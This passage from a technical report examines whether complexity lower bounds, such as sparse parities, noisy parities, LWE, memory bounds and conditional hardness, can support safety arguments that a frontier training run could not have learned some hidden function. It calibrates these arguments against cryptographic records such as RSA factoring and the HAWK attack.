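| *Two Speeds of Learning* | n = 40, k = 3 | 9,880 |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | n = 50, k = 4 | 230,300 |
| Barak and colleagues, four-layer network | n = 30, k = 7 | 2.0 million |

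The safety argument's example has 1.7 × 10^13 candidate sets, about 8 million times as many as the last row. The limit of the reference run's query budget is larger by another factor of 10^12.

### Noisy parities and learning with errors

Learning parity with noise, a problem from cryptography, is a harder test. The hidden set can be any subset of the n bits, so it contains about half of them on average, and a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. In *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) trained two-layer networks on this problem with Adam, using unlimited fresh examples and a single GPU. The next table gives the time a network took to reach 80% accuracy on correctly labelled data.

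| Wrong labels | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39 seconds | 139 seconds |
| 45% | 70 seconds | 374 seconds |
| 49% | 197 seconds | 1,576 seconds |
| 49.5% | 323 seconds | No success in 3 hours |
| 49.8% | 730 seconds | No success in 3 hours |

At n = 30, there are about 10^9 candidate sets, roughly 500 times as many as in any of the sparse parity tests above. But the inputs are short: at n = 20, only about a million different inputs exist, so a long training run uses each one many times, which would never happen with hundreds of random bits.

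Jiang and colleagues also report solving a problem with 125 bits and 25% wrong labels in about 3.5 hours. A conventional algorithm first combined 1.2 × 10^10 examples into 1.1 × 10^8 examples of 26 bits with 49.8% wrong labels. The method then guessed six of those bits and trained networks on the other 20, so the result does not show that a neural network can learn a parity of size n = 125.

Learning with errors is a related problem that uses whole numbers modulo q instead of bits. Each example gives a list of random numbers and their weighted sum plus a small error. The weights are the secret. *SALSA* (Wenger 2022) trained transformers to predict the sum and recovered the secrets of small and medium-sized problems in which most weights were 0 and the rest were 1.

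Later attacks first process the data so that most of the random numbers become small. The secret bits at the remaining positions are hard to recover, and researchers call them "cruel" bits. According to *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for this problem, existing attacks using transformers with only four layers could recover secrets with 3 or 4 cruel bits equal to 1. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) recovers secrets with more than 3 such bits by using more data and repeating it. Its experiments use 400 million synthetic examples, and it fits a scaling law that relates success to the amount of data and the amount of repetition.

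The number of cruel bits corresponds only roughly to k, because sums modulo a large number can give partial information where a parity gives none. That number has stayed in single digits even though the full secrets are much longer.

### Extrapolating to n = 1,000

Barak and colleagues summarise their training times as at most c·n^(αk) steps, where c and α are small constants that depend on the type of network. Their estimates are coarse and use only three values of n (10, 20 and 30). Given the time at n = 10, they choose the smallest exponent that covers the times at n = 20 and n = 30. They describe the results as order-of-magnitude upper limits.

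The formula forecasts the training time for k = 10 at n = 1,000 by multiplying the time at n = 30 by (1,000/30)^(10α). This factor is 1.7 × 10^15 with α = 1 and 5.1 × 10^13 with α = 0.9. An error of 0.1 in α changes the forecast 33-fold, and an error of 0.25 changes it about 6,400-fold. The time at n = 30 is also missing, since Barak and colleagues tested no k above 8.

The constant c adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a network takes exactly 10^5 steps at n = 30 and k = 4, the upper limit in the experiments. Each row of the next table fits this result equally well.

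| c | α | Forecast steps for n = 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 1 × 10^13 |

With one example per step, the last forecast is within the range of current training runs, and the first exceeds that range by a factor of about 10^11. Measuring training times at other small values of n and k would narrow the choice of forecast, but only if the same power law held up to n = 1,000.

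In the experiments, the measured exponent rises on larger problems, and eventually more than half the runs fail to finish within 10^5 steps. Barak and colleagues think this happens because noise moves the weights away from their starting values before the small push on the hidden bits has added up, and the push changes as the weights move. Larger batches would reduce this problem by averaging more examples before each step. The rise in the exponent may therefore come partly from the experiments' constant learning rate and small batches, so a safety argument can't rely on that rise for a run with batches of 10^8 tokens.

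The majority-vote formula doesn't require fitting an exponent. For n = 1,001 and k = 10, the gradient signal on the hidden bits equals the noise after about 3 × 10^23 examples, or about 3 billion times 10^14 tokens. But this figure is for one neuron with all its weights equal to 1. By the query-budget test, the reference run could still learn a 10-sparse parity on 1,000 bits, and the experiments with sparse starting weights show that some networks can learn from fewer examples if they are wider.

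Extrapolating from small-scale training times for noisy parities can be badly misleading. With 40% wrong labels, going from 20 bits to 30 multiplied the training time by about 3.6. If the same growth continued, one GPU would need about 12 days for 100 bits. In that time, a chip like Microsoft's, running at peak speed, could make about 4 × 10^20 queries, but there are 10^30 candidate sets. Unless the network found a method beyond statistical queries, the trend would have to end long before 100 bits.

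## How unknown constants and lower-order terms move the crossover

The crossover is where a lower bound first exceeds a training run's query budget. If the bound is exactly binom(n,k), the crossover for parities on 1,000 bits falls between k = 10 and k = 11 with the reference run's budget of 1.7 × 10^25 queries. The number of queries a real run needs could differ from binom(n,k) by a constant factor, by lower-order terms that asymptotic notation drops, or by a constant in the exponent. A constant factor usually moves the crossover only a little, but a constant in the exponent can move it almost anywhere.

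### A constant in front of the bound

Suppose a run needs C·binom(n,k) queries, where C is unknown. Raising k by one multiplies binom(n,k) by (n − k)/(k + 1), which is 90 for n = 1,000 and k = 10. If C is 1/1,000, the budget covers 1,000 times as many candidate sets, and k can rise by log 1,000 / log 90, or about 1.5. In whole bits, the largest k within the budget goes from 10 to 12.

| Queries needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
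|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 × binom(n,k) | 17 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 × binom(n,k) | 22 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| binom(n,k) | 29 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| binom(n,k) / 1,000 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| binom(n,k) / 10^6 | No limit | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Constants matter much more at n = 100. With 29 hidden bits, one more bit multiplies the number of candidate sets by only 2.4, and this ratio falls towards 1 as k approaches 50. Changing C by a factor of 1,000 therefore moves the crossover by 11 bits, rather than the 8 the formula predicts. If C is one millionth, the budget covers every parity on 100 bits, so the bound excludes none of them.

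The constants left out of the derivation of the query-budget test are fairly small. Yang's theorem may be weaker by a logarithmic factor, which would make C about 1/58. The largest of a trillion sampling errors is about eight times the typical one, and because the tolerance is squared, this would make C about 64. Between these two values of C, the largest k changes by at most one when n is 1,000 or more, but ranges from 25 to 34 when n = 100.

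Long sequences and rare data have the same effect as a large C, because they reduce the budget, and dividing the budget by 1,000 is equivalent to multiplying the bound by 1,000. Redundancy among a network's queries, as in the widest network that Barak and colleagues trained, also has this effect.

### Factorials and logarithms

For a fixed k and large n, binom(n,k) is close to n^k/k!, and theorists can drop the constant k! and write n^k. But 10! is about 3.6 million, and 29! is about 9 × 10^30. For n = 100 and k = 29, n^k is 10^58, while binom(n,k) is about 1.2 × 10^25.

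Two other common approximations, (n/k)^k and (en/k)^k with e ≈ 2.718, keep part of the factorial. The number of candidate sets always lies between them. The next table gives the largest k within the budget for each formula.

| Formula | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^k | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| (n/ln n)^k | 18 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| (en/k)^k | 23 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| binom(n,k) | 29 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
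| (n/k)^k | No limit | 13 | 8 | 4 |

A 13-sparse parity on 100 bits has only 7 × 10^15 candidate sets, about two billion times fewer than the budget covers, but someone who estimated the count as n^k would conclude that it was out of reach. The estimate (n/k)^k is too low instead. At n = 100, the exact count excludes every k from 30 to 70, while (n/k)^k never rises above about 10^16, so someone who used it would exclude no value of k.

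The second row of the table shows the effect of logarithmic factors. A single factor of ln n is about 7 at n = 1,000 and rarely changes k. But some bounds lose a factor of ln n for each hidden bit, which turns n^k into (n/ln n)^k. In asymptotic notation this is n^(k(1−o(1))), where the o(1) term is ln ln n divided by ln n. This term shrinks to zero very slowly. It is 0.28 at n = 1,000 and 0.19 at n = 1,000,000, and reaches 0.1 only at about n = 3 × 10^15.

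### A constant in the exponent

Many hardness results have the form n^Ω(k). For example, Barak and colleagues report a common belief that learning sparse parities takes n^Ω(k) steps when even a tiny share of the labels is wrong. Since the Ω is in the exponent, this means at least n^(ck) steps for some positive constant c, which could be 1 or 0.01.

Changing c rescales k. A parity with 16 hidden bits has the same lower bound at c = 0.5 as one with 8 hidden bits at c = 1. At n = 1,000, a constant in front of the bound would have to be 10^−24 to reduce the 16-bit bound as much as halving c from 1 does.

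| c | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.1 | No limit | 84 | 63 | 42 |

So we can conclude almost nothing about a particular run from a theorem that gives n^Ω(k) without a value for c. The wide range of c in the table is plausible, since power laws with exponents from 0.34 to 0.85 fitted the same small experiment equally well.

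### Functions that grow at different rates

Other hard learning problems have a single size n and no separate k, and their lower bounds can take several forms. The budget is about 2^83.8, so when a bound is written as a power of 2, the crossover is the n at which the exponent reaches 83.8. For instance, n^(log₂ n) equals 2^((log₂ n)²), so its crossover is where log₂ n is √83.8, or about 9.15, which gives an n of about 570.

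| Lower bound | Crossover in n | Crossover with a budget 10^6 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 84 | 104 |
| 2^(0.1n) | 840 | 1,040 |
| 2^√n | 7,000 | 10,800 |
| n^(log₂ n) | 570 | 1,160 |
| n^(0.1 log₂ n) | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^9 |
| n^(log₂ log₂ n) | 760,000 | 8 million |
| n^10 | 330 | 1,330 |

Every row except the last is superpolynomial, yet the polynomial n^10 exceeds the budget at a smaller n than any of them but 2^n.

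The crossover of a slow-growing function is also very sensitive to constants. A factor of 0.1 in the exponent multiplies the crossover of 2^n by ten, but that of n^(log₂ n) by about 900,000. Theorists usually write "log n" without a base, because changing the base only multiplies the logarithm by a constant. In the exponent, however, that constant moves the crossover of n^(log n) from 570 with base 2 to about 2,000 with natural logarithms and 105,000 with base 10.

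A recent result on factoring whole numbers is an extreme case. For a number M, Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, proved that a certain algorithm takes an expected time of at most

exp((1 + o(1)) · (ln M)^(1/2) · (ln ln M)^(1/2)).

In November 2026, Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic with a proposed proof of a guarantee that grows more slowly. If the proof is correct, the power of ln M falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the constant in the exponent is 105 instead of 1, as Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports. Without lower-order terms, the proposed guarantee is

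exp(105 · (ln M)^(1/3) · (ln ln M)^(2/3)).

For a 2,048-bit number, the old formula gives about 10^44 steps and the new one about 10^1,921. Trying every possible factor up to its square root would take about 10^308. The new guarantee is better only for numbers with more than about 6 × 10^13 bits. Both formulas give upper bounds, and practical methods are much faster than either, but a lower bound can have a similar constant in its exponent.

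### Growth in compute

The budget also grows, fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, it takes log 90 / log 5, or about 2.8 years, for the budget to cover one more hidden bit at n = 1,000. One more bit takes about six months at n = 100, 4.4 years at n = 10,000 and 7.6 years at n = 1,000,000. The figure for n = 1,000,000 would be 8.8 years if the budget grew fourfold a year and 6.8 years if it grew sixfold.

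The first extra bit can come sooner if the budget is already close to the amount required. At n = 1,000, k = 11 requires 1.4 times the reference budget. Growth would reach that in less than three months, and Grok 4 already exceeded it. At n = 1,000,000, k = 5 requires 500 times the reference budget, or nearly four years of growth.

So for parities with large n, a statement about which k are out of reach stays roughly correct for several years. Compute grows a millionfold in about 8.6 years, so the last column of the previous table also shows where the crossovers would be by then. Uncertainty about a constant in the exponent can easily shift the crossover more than a decade of compute growth does.

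### Concrete and asymptotic security

Cryptographers have long had to turn asymptotic formulas into numbers to recommend key lengths. A scheme is asymptotically secure if every polynomial-time attack eventually fails as the key gets longer. It is concretely secure at a given key length if an attacker who spends at most a stated number of operations succeeds with at most a stated probability. A safety argument about one training run needs a claim of the concrete kind.

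An asymptotically faster algorithm can still be slower at the sizes used in practice. One of the papers that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 contains a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, but at real key sizes it is "dramatically slower", according to Anthropic, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need at least 2^1,000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

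Cryptographers still took the result seriously. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, an independent review group described the computation required as "galactic" but expects improvements soon. The group wants to know whether those improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic said the finding lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice these standards use. An asymptotic result can therefore be a reason to look for concrete attacks even when it doesn't provide one.

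Polynomial time does not guarantee a practical attack either. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* considers a hypothetical algorithm that takes n^10 operations to factor an n-bit number. For n = 2,048, that is 1.3 × 10^33 operations, or 41 million years on a machine that performs 10^18 a second. The best factoring method in practical use takes superpolynomial time but would probably be faster at this size.

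### Fitting the sieve formula to a record

That method is the number field sieve. It first collects billions of relations between numbers that split into small primes, and then combines them by solving a huge system of linear equations modulo 2. Its speed determines how long the keys must be in RSA, a widely used encryption and signature scheme, because anyone who factors the public number M can compute the private key. Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé (2020), in *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve*, give the usual formula for its running time as

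exp(1.923 · (ln M)^(1/3) · (ln ln M)^(2/3) · (1 + o(1))).

A common way to choose a key length is to set the o(1) to zero, compare the formula with a record computation, and scale up from there. According to Le Gluher and colleagues, this is the international standard for RSA.

RSA-250 is a challenge number with 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. Its natural logarithm is 574, and the logarithm of that is 6.35. The two powers in the formula come to 8.31 and 3.43, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.31 × 3.43 ≈ 54.8, and e^54.8 is about 6.4 × 10^23 operations.

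Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Factorization of RSA-250*, report that the actual computation took about 2,700 core-years on processors running at 2.1 billion cycles a second. That is

2,700 × (3.16 × 10^7) × (2.1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 cycles.

The formula's estimate is therefore about 3,600 times too high. A processor can perform more than one operation per cycle, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Scaling from the record uses only the ratio between two values of the formula, so the error cancels as long as it is a similar factor at other sizes.

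The formula's ratios have been close to the measured ones for numbers of similar size. One team's sieving took about 800 core-years for RSA-240 and, a few months later, about 2,450 for RSA-250. The ratio is 3.1, and the formula gives 2.7. In September 2026, two other teams each factored a larger number on graphics processors (GPUs). RSA-260 (862 bits) took about 4,900 GPU-days, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. RSA-896 (896 bits) took about 30 GPU-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI*. That is 2.2 times as much GPU time, and the formula gives 2.6, though the two teams may not have used identical hardware or software.

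New software and hardware change the starting point. Eric Lu, who factored RSA-260, estimates that his optimised code made sieving about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art. He used the same algorithm, so the improvement was in the constant. New records are needed because of such changes. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, calls regular records necessary for updating key-size recommendations.

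The formula predicts that factoring a 1,024-bit key takes 204 times as much computation as factoring RSA-250, or about 550,000 core-years. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), an article in a Russian computing magazine, gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because such estimates generally start from the same factoring records.

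For a 2,048-bit key, the predicted increase is a factor of 2.4 × 10^11, which makes the total about 4 × 10^31 cycles, or 2^105. Published estimates are somewhat higher. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses 2^107 operations, and Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2^112. Even for this heavily studied problem, estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they count different operations.

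### The dropped term in the sieve formula

Le Gluher and colleagues question whether setting the o(1) to zero is justified at all. They derive an expansion for it whose first two terms are

4 ln ln ln M / (3 ln ln M) and −3.2 / ln ln M.

For a 2,048-bit number, the first term is 0.36 and the second is −0.44, so neither is close to zero. Putting them into the formula gives the following amounts of computation.

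| Terms kept | RSA-250 | 2,048-bit key | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 2.4 × 10^11 |
| First | 1.1 × 10^33 | 1.0 × 10^48 | 8.9 × 10^14 |
| First two | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.9 × 10^32 | 2.7 × 10^11 |

Adding the first term makes the estimate for RSA-250 much worse. With both terms, the estimate is only about six times the measured number of cycles, but this may be luck. Le Gluher and colleagues computed more than a hundred terms and found that the series appears to converge only when M exceeds exp(exp(25)), a number with about 10^11 bits, so at practical sizes adding terms does not reliably improve the estimate.

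Scaling from a record works better than using the formula alone because the ratios vary much less than the amounts of computation, but ratios can also be badly wrong. Le Gluher and colleagues construct a function with the same asymptotic form, apart from the constant 1.923, that is about 2^16 at 2,048 bits. Dropping its o(1) gives 2^61. Between 512 and 2,048 bits the function grows by a factor of about 2^9, while the simplified formula predicts 2^28. Even after calibration at 512 bits, the formula would overestimate the function's value at 2,048 bits by a factor of about 500,000.

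### What records cannot rule out

A calibrated formula gives the amount of computation a known attack needs. This is not a lower bound, because someone could find an attack that needs less. Arjen Lenstra writes in a survey of factoring that the only evidence that factoring is hard is that no one has found a fast, practical method.

An attacker may also not need to solve the problem whose running time the formula describes. In 2026, researchers in California and France showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring M, a shortcut that factoring records would not have predicted. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number, without the padding that normally protects signatures. Tom's Hardware reports that the method lowers the number of operations from 2^80 to 2^65 for 1,024-bit keys and from 2^112 to 2^90 for 2,048-bit keys. The researchers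 carried out the 1,024-bit attack in about 1,380 core-years, according to Xakep.

Better methods can also lower the constant in the exponent. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to break HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version (a factor of about 67 million), from 2^150 to 2^108 for the middle one, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the largest. Anthropic says the attack halves the effective key size. The attack is still exponential, so HAWK's asymptotic description hardly changed.

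### What is missing for learning

Calibration works for RSA because the algorithm is public, a single parameter sets the difficulty, and researchers have factored increasingly large numbers. Learning sparse parities has none of these advantages. Gradient training does not follow one fixed algorithm for finding the hidden bits, and its speed depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer. The constants Barak and colleagues fitted differ between types of network, so one measured on a two-layer network may be wrong for a transformer.

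The extrapolation is also much longer for sparse parities than for factoring. The sieve formula predicts that the work grows by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^10 from RSA-896 to a 2,048-bit key. The reference budget is about 8 × 10^18 times the size of the largest sparse-parity experiment.

Experiments that take little compute could close some of this gap. Consider a parity with n = 1,000 and k = 5, which has 8 × 10^12 candidate sets. If the rule of n^(k−1) examples is right, a network needs about 10^12 examples to learn it. For a two-layer network with 100 neurons, and thus about 10^5 weights, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 10^17 FLOP. One of Microsoft's chips would take about 20 minutes at the speed it reaches in training, though such a small network would probably use it less efficiently. For k = 6, the same calculation gives two weeks. A series of such tests, with several architectures and optimizers,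 could show whether the rule continues to hold and how much the constants change, much as the RSA challenges have tested the difficulty of factoring since 1991.

Even a long series would measure only the methods people had tried. Determined attackers have worked on factoring for decades, whereas researchers ran the parity experiments mostly to explain how training works, and few have tried to make a large network learn the hardest parity it can.

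### Which errors give false reassurance

If a developer uses too small a constant in a safety argument, the estimated lower bound is too low, and the developer tests unnecessarily for some behaviour that the model could not have learned. If the constant is too large, the developer rules out a behaviour that the model may have learned, and nobody looks for it. Using n^k for binom(n,k), counting tokens instead of queries, and taking c = 1 when the theorem gives only n^Ω(k) can all cause this second error.

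Cryptographers have the same problem, since overestimating how much computation an attack needs leads to keys that are too short, so they leave a large margin. By the sieve formula, a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. With the same margin over the reference budget, a safety argument could rule out a parity only if binom(n,k) were at least 5.8 × 10^35. No k meets this threshold for n = 100, and the smallest k that does is 17 for n = 1,000, 11 for n = 10,000 and 7 for n = 1,000,000, compared with 11, 8 and 5 without a margin.

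This margin would cover about 15 years of growth in compute, or a constant in front of the bound as small as 3 × 10^−11, but not a change in the exponent like the one for HAWK, from 2^288 to 2^182. For n = 1,000 and k = 17 there are 2.5 × 10^36 candidate sets. If training needed only that number raised to the power 182/288, about 10^23 queries would be enough, and the reference run makes more than 100 times as many.

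## Other lower bounds with the same numbers put in

Learning theory also has lower bounds on memory, bounds for small neural networks, and bounds that rest on assumptions about problems outside learning. Some of them do not depend on premise 2 of the safety argument, that gradient training learns only through approximate averages. But most of them rule nothing out at the sizes of frontier runs.

### Memory

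Gaussian elimination finds a parity on n bits from about n examples, but it has to store them, which takes about n² bits. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner that sees a stream of random examples and has fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples exponential in n. The theorem allows unlimited computation between examples, so within this memory limit it covers SGD on any network and at any numerical precision, as long as every example is fresh.

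Raz's theorem applies only to learners with less than n²/25 bits of memory. The training state of a large run is about 10^14 bits, so the theorem applies to the run only when n is above 5 × 10^7. The run then needs at least 2^(αn) examples, for some positive α whose value Raz does not give. The missing value hardly matters here, since even α = 10^−6 would mean at least 2^50, or about 10^15, examples.

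But no pre-training example is that long. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so one of Microsoft's sequences of 16,384 tokens holds at most about 280,000 bits. For inputs of that length, the theorem only restricts learners with less than about 3 × 10^9 bits of memory. Training a model with just 33 million parameters using AdamW already takes more memory than that.

Longer sequences would not change the conclusion, because the run would have too little data to identify a parity at the lengths where the memory bound applies. Identifying a parity takes about n examples of n bits each, or n² bits of data. A run of 10^14 tokens contains at most 1.7 × 10^15 bits, enough for n up to about 41 million. The memory bound starts to apply at n = 50 million.

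Repeating data weakens the bound only slightly. Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023) proved in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* that a learner who makes any fixed number of passes over the data still needs either on the order of n² bits of memory or exponentially many examples. The paper does not specify the constants.

For k-sparse parities the memory requirement is much smaller. In *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, Kol, Raz and Tal (2017) proved that a learner needs either on the order of nk bits of memory or a number of examples exponential in k. With ten features out of a hundred, as in the safety argument, nk is 1,000 bits, and the training state is about 10^11 times larger. If we take the unknown constant as 1 and keep k = 10, the state would be too small only if n exceeded about 10^13.

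Memory bounds would become useful if someone proved that SGD can store information about its examples in only a small part of its state, which nobody has done for a large model. If a run could use only 10^8 bits, a millionth of the total, Raz's threshold would fall to n = 50,000.

### Shallow networks

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, hide a parity inside a small network. The inputs are n independent Gaussian numbers. With two hidden inputs, four ReLU neurons are enough to compute

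|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|,

because each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The size of the output is twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. The output is positive if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise, so its sign is a parity of two bits.

With m hidden inputs, the construction uses 2^m neurons, one for each pattern of signs. Reversing the sign of any hidden input reverses the sign of the output, so two networks with different hidden sets are uncorrelated. There are binom(n,m) such networks, as many as there are m-sparse parities. The paper's bound is n^Ω(log w) for a network with w neurons, which is superpolynomial if w grows with n.

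For ReLU neurons, m must be even, because the terms cancel completely when m is odd and greater than 1. The next table lists the smallest networks whose count exceeds the reference run's query budget of 1.7 × 10^25.

| n | Hidden inputs, m | Neurons, 2^m | binom(n,m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4,096 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 256 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
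| 1,000,000 | 6 | 64 | 1.4 × 10^33 |

A network with 4,096 neurons can compute functions that the reference run could not learn, according to the query-budget test. This is the strongest exclusion among the bounds here, but it concerns specially built networks, and most networks of that size may be easy to learn. When the output is a number rather than a yes-or-no label, the bound covers only correlational queries.

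The second limit is serious, because a learner that can square the labels finds the hidden inputs easily. In the four-neuron example, the output is large only when both hidden inputs are large. In general, the average of xᵢ² over the data, with each example weighted by its squared label, is 1 + 2/m for a hidden input and 1 for any other. With m = 12, the average is 17% higher for hidden inputs, whatever the value of n. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gives an algorithm whose running time is a fixed polynomial in n times a large function of the network's size and weights. When SGD repeats its data, its updates can also include terms in the squared label, so the bound may not apply to such a run.

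Squaring a yes-or-no label gives no information, and for such labels Goel and colleagues prove a bound that covers all statistical queries. An exclusion based on this bound is about as reliable as one for sparse parities and depends on premise 2 in the same way.

In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020) obtain a bound of n^Ω(w) for networks with w neurons, instead of n^Ω(log w). Their networks depend on a hidden plane in the input space. The neurons point in evenly spaced directions around the plane and have alternating signs, which cancels all correlation with simple polynomials.

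The full theorem requires either a query with tolerance below n^(−Ω(w)) or at least 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries. The exponent in the number of queries has no stated value. If it is n^(1/2), the number of queries at n = 1,000 is about 3 × 10^9, and if it is n^(1/4), the number is 49. The reference run can make 1.7 × 10^17 queries, so in both cases the theorem excludes nothing at n = 1,000, no matter how many neurons the network has.

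### Parities with wrong labels

A lower bound for every possible method would make premise 2 unnecessary. For parities with correct labels, no such bound can be large, because Gaussian elimination learns them quickly. For sparse parities with some wrong labels, theorists have only conjectured such a bound, and it can't exceed the running times of known algorithms.

Trying every candidate set takes about n^k steps. Valiant (2012), in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, lowered the exponent from k to ωk/3, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω operations). The best known value of ω in 2012 was about 2.37, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.8k. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 (cited in Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential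 3-SAT algorithm*), which lowers the exponent to 0.75k. The smallest possible value, ω = 2, would give 0.67k. No known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

| Formula | Value for n = 1,000, k = 10 | Largest k within 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| n^k | 10^30 | 8 |
| n^(0.8k) | 10^24 | 10 |
| n^(0.75k) | 3 × 10^22 | 11 |
| n^(2k/3) | 10^20 | 13 |
| binom(n,k) | 2.6 × 10^23 | 11 |

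At k = 10, the formula for Valiant's algorithm, n^(0.8k), gives 10^24, which is a million times smaller than n^k but about four times the exact number of candidate sets. Exhaustive search would therefore be faster by these formulas, though the comparison is unreliable. The formula n^(0.8k) omits factors that could make Valiant's algorithm much faster, just as n^k omits the division by k! that reduces the count for exhaustive search. It also omits the extra work required by noisy labels and the very large constants of the fastest matrix multiplication methods, both of which would make the algorithm slower.

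If few labels are wrong, a much simpler method works for every k. Suppose n = 1,000 and 1% of the labels are wrong. The probability that 1,000 random examples all have correct labels is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A learner can therefore run Gaussian elimination on one random set of 1,000 examples after another and check each solution on further examples. Each attempt takes about 10^9 operations, so the total is about 2 × 10^13, which takes well under a second on one of Microsoft's chips. The method stays within 10^26 operations as long as no more than about 3.8% of the labels are wrong.

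The conjecture is even less useful at n = 100, because Jiang and colleagues solved a 125-bit problem with 25% wrong labels. No bound covering all methods can therefore rule out learning a 100-bit parity at that noise level, although gradient training alone may still fail to learn one.

### Bounds that rest on assumptions

Many hardness results in learning are conditional, meaning they show that a fast learner would also solve some other problem faster than theorists believe possible. For example, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) gives a method for learning functions that depend on only k directions in a d-dimensional input space, where the number of examples is d raised to a polynomial in k and the other parameters. It also derives nearly matching lower bounds from a cryptographic assumption. Neither result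 gives a number for a training run without the coefficients of that polynomial.

Another common assumption concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some positive constant c, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. The strong version (SETH) holds that c approaches 1 as the maximum clause length grows.

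In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms count all the satisfying choices, for any fixed clause length, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict ETH. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's computer-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does, but that bound also refutes ETH. The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

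Several learning bounds lost their support:

- Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing*, used a randomised form of ETH. They showed that finding a decision tree of size s on n variables takes more than roughly n^(log log s) steps if the learner must output a decision tree.
- Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and colleagues (2016), in *On the Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, ruled out times of the form 2^(o(√k)) times a polynomial for a related problem, finding sparse solutions to equations modulo 2. They assumed that finding k mutually connected points in a network takes n^Ω(k) steps, which ETH implied.
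- Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017), in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, used SETH to show that certain training problems take time close to the square of the number of examples.

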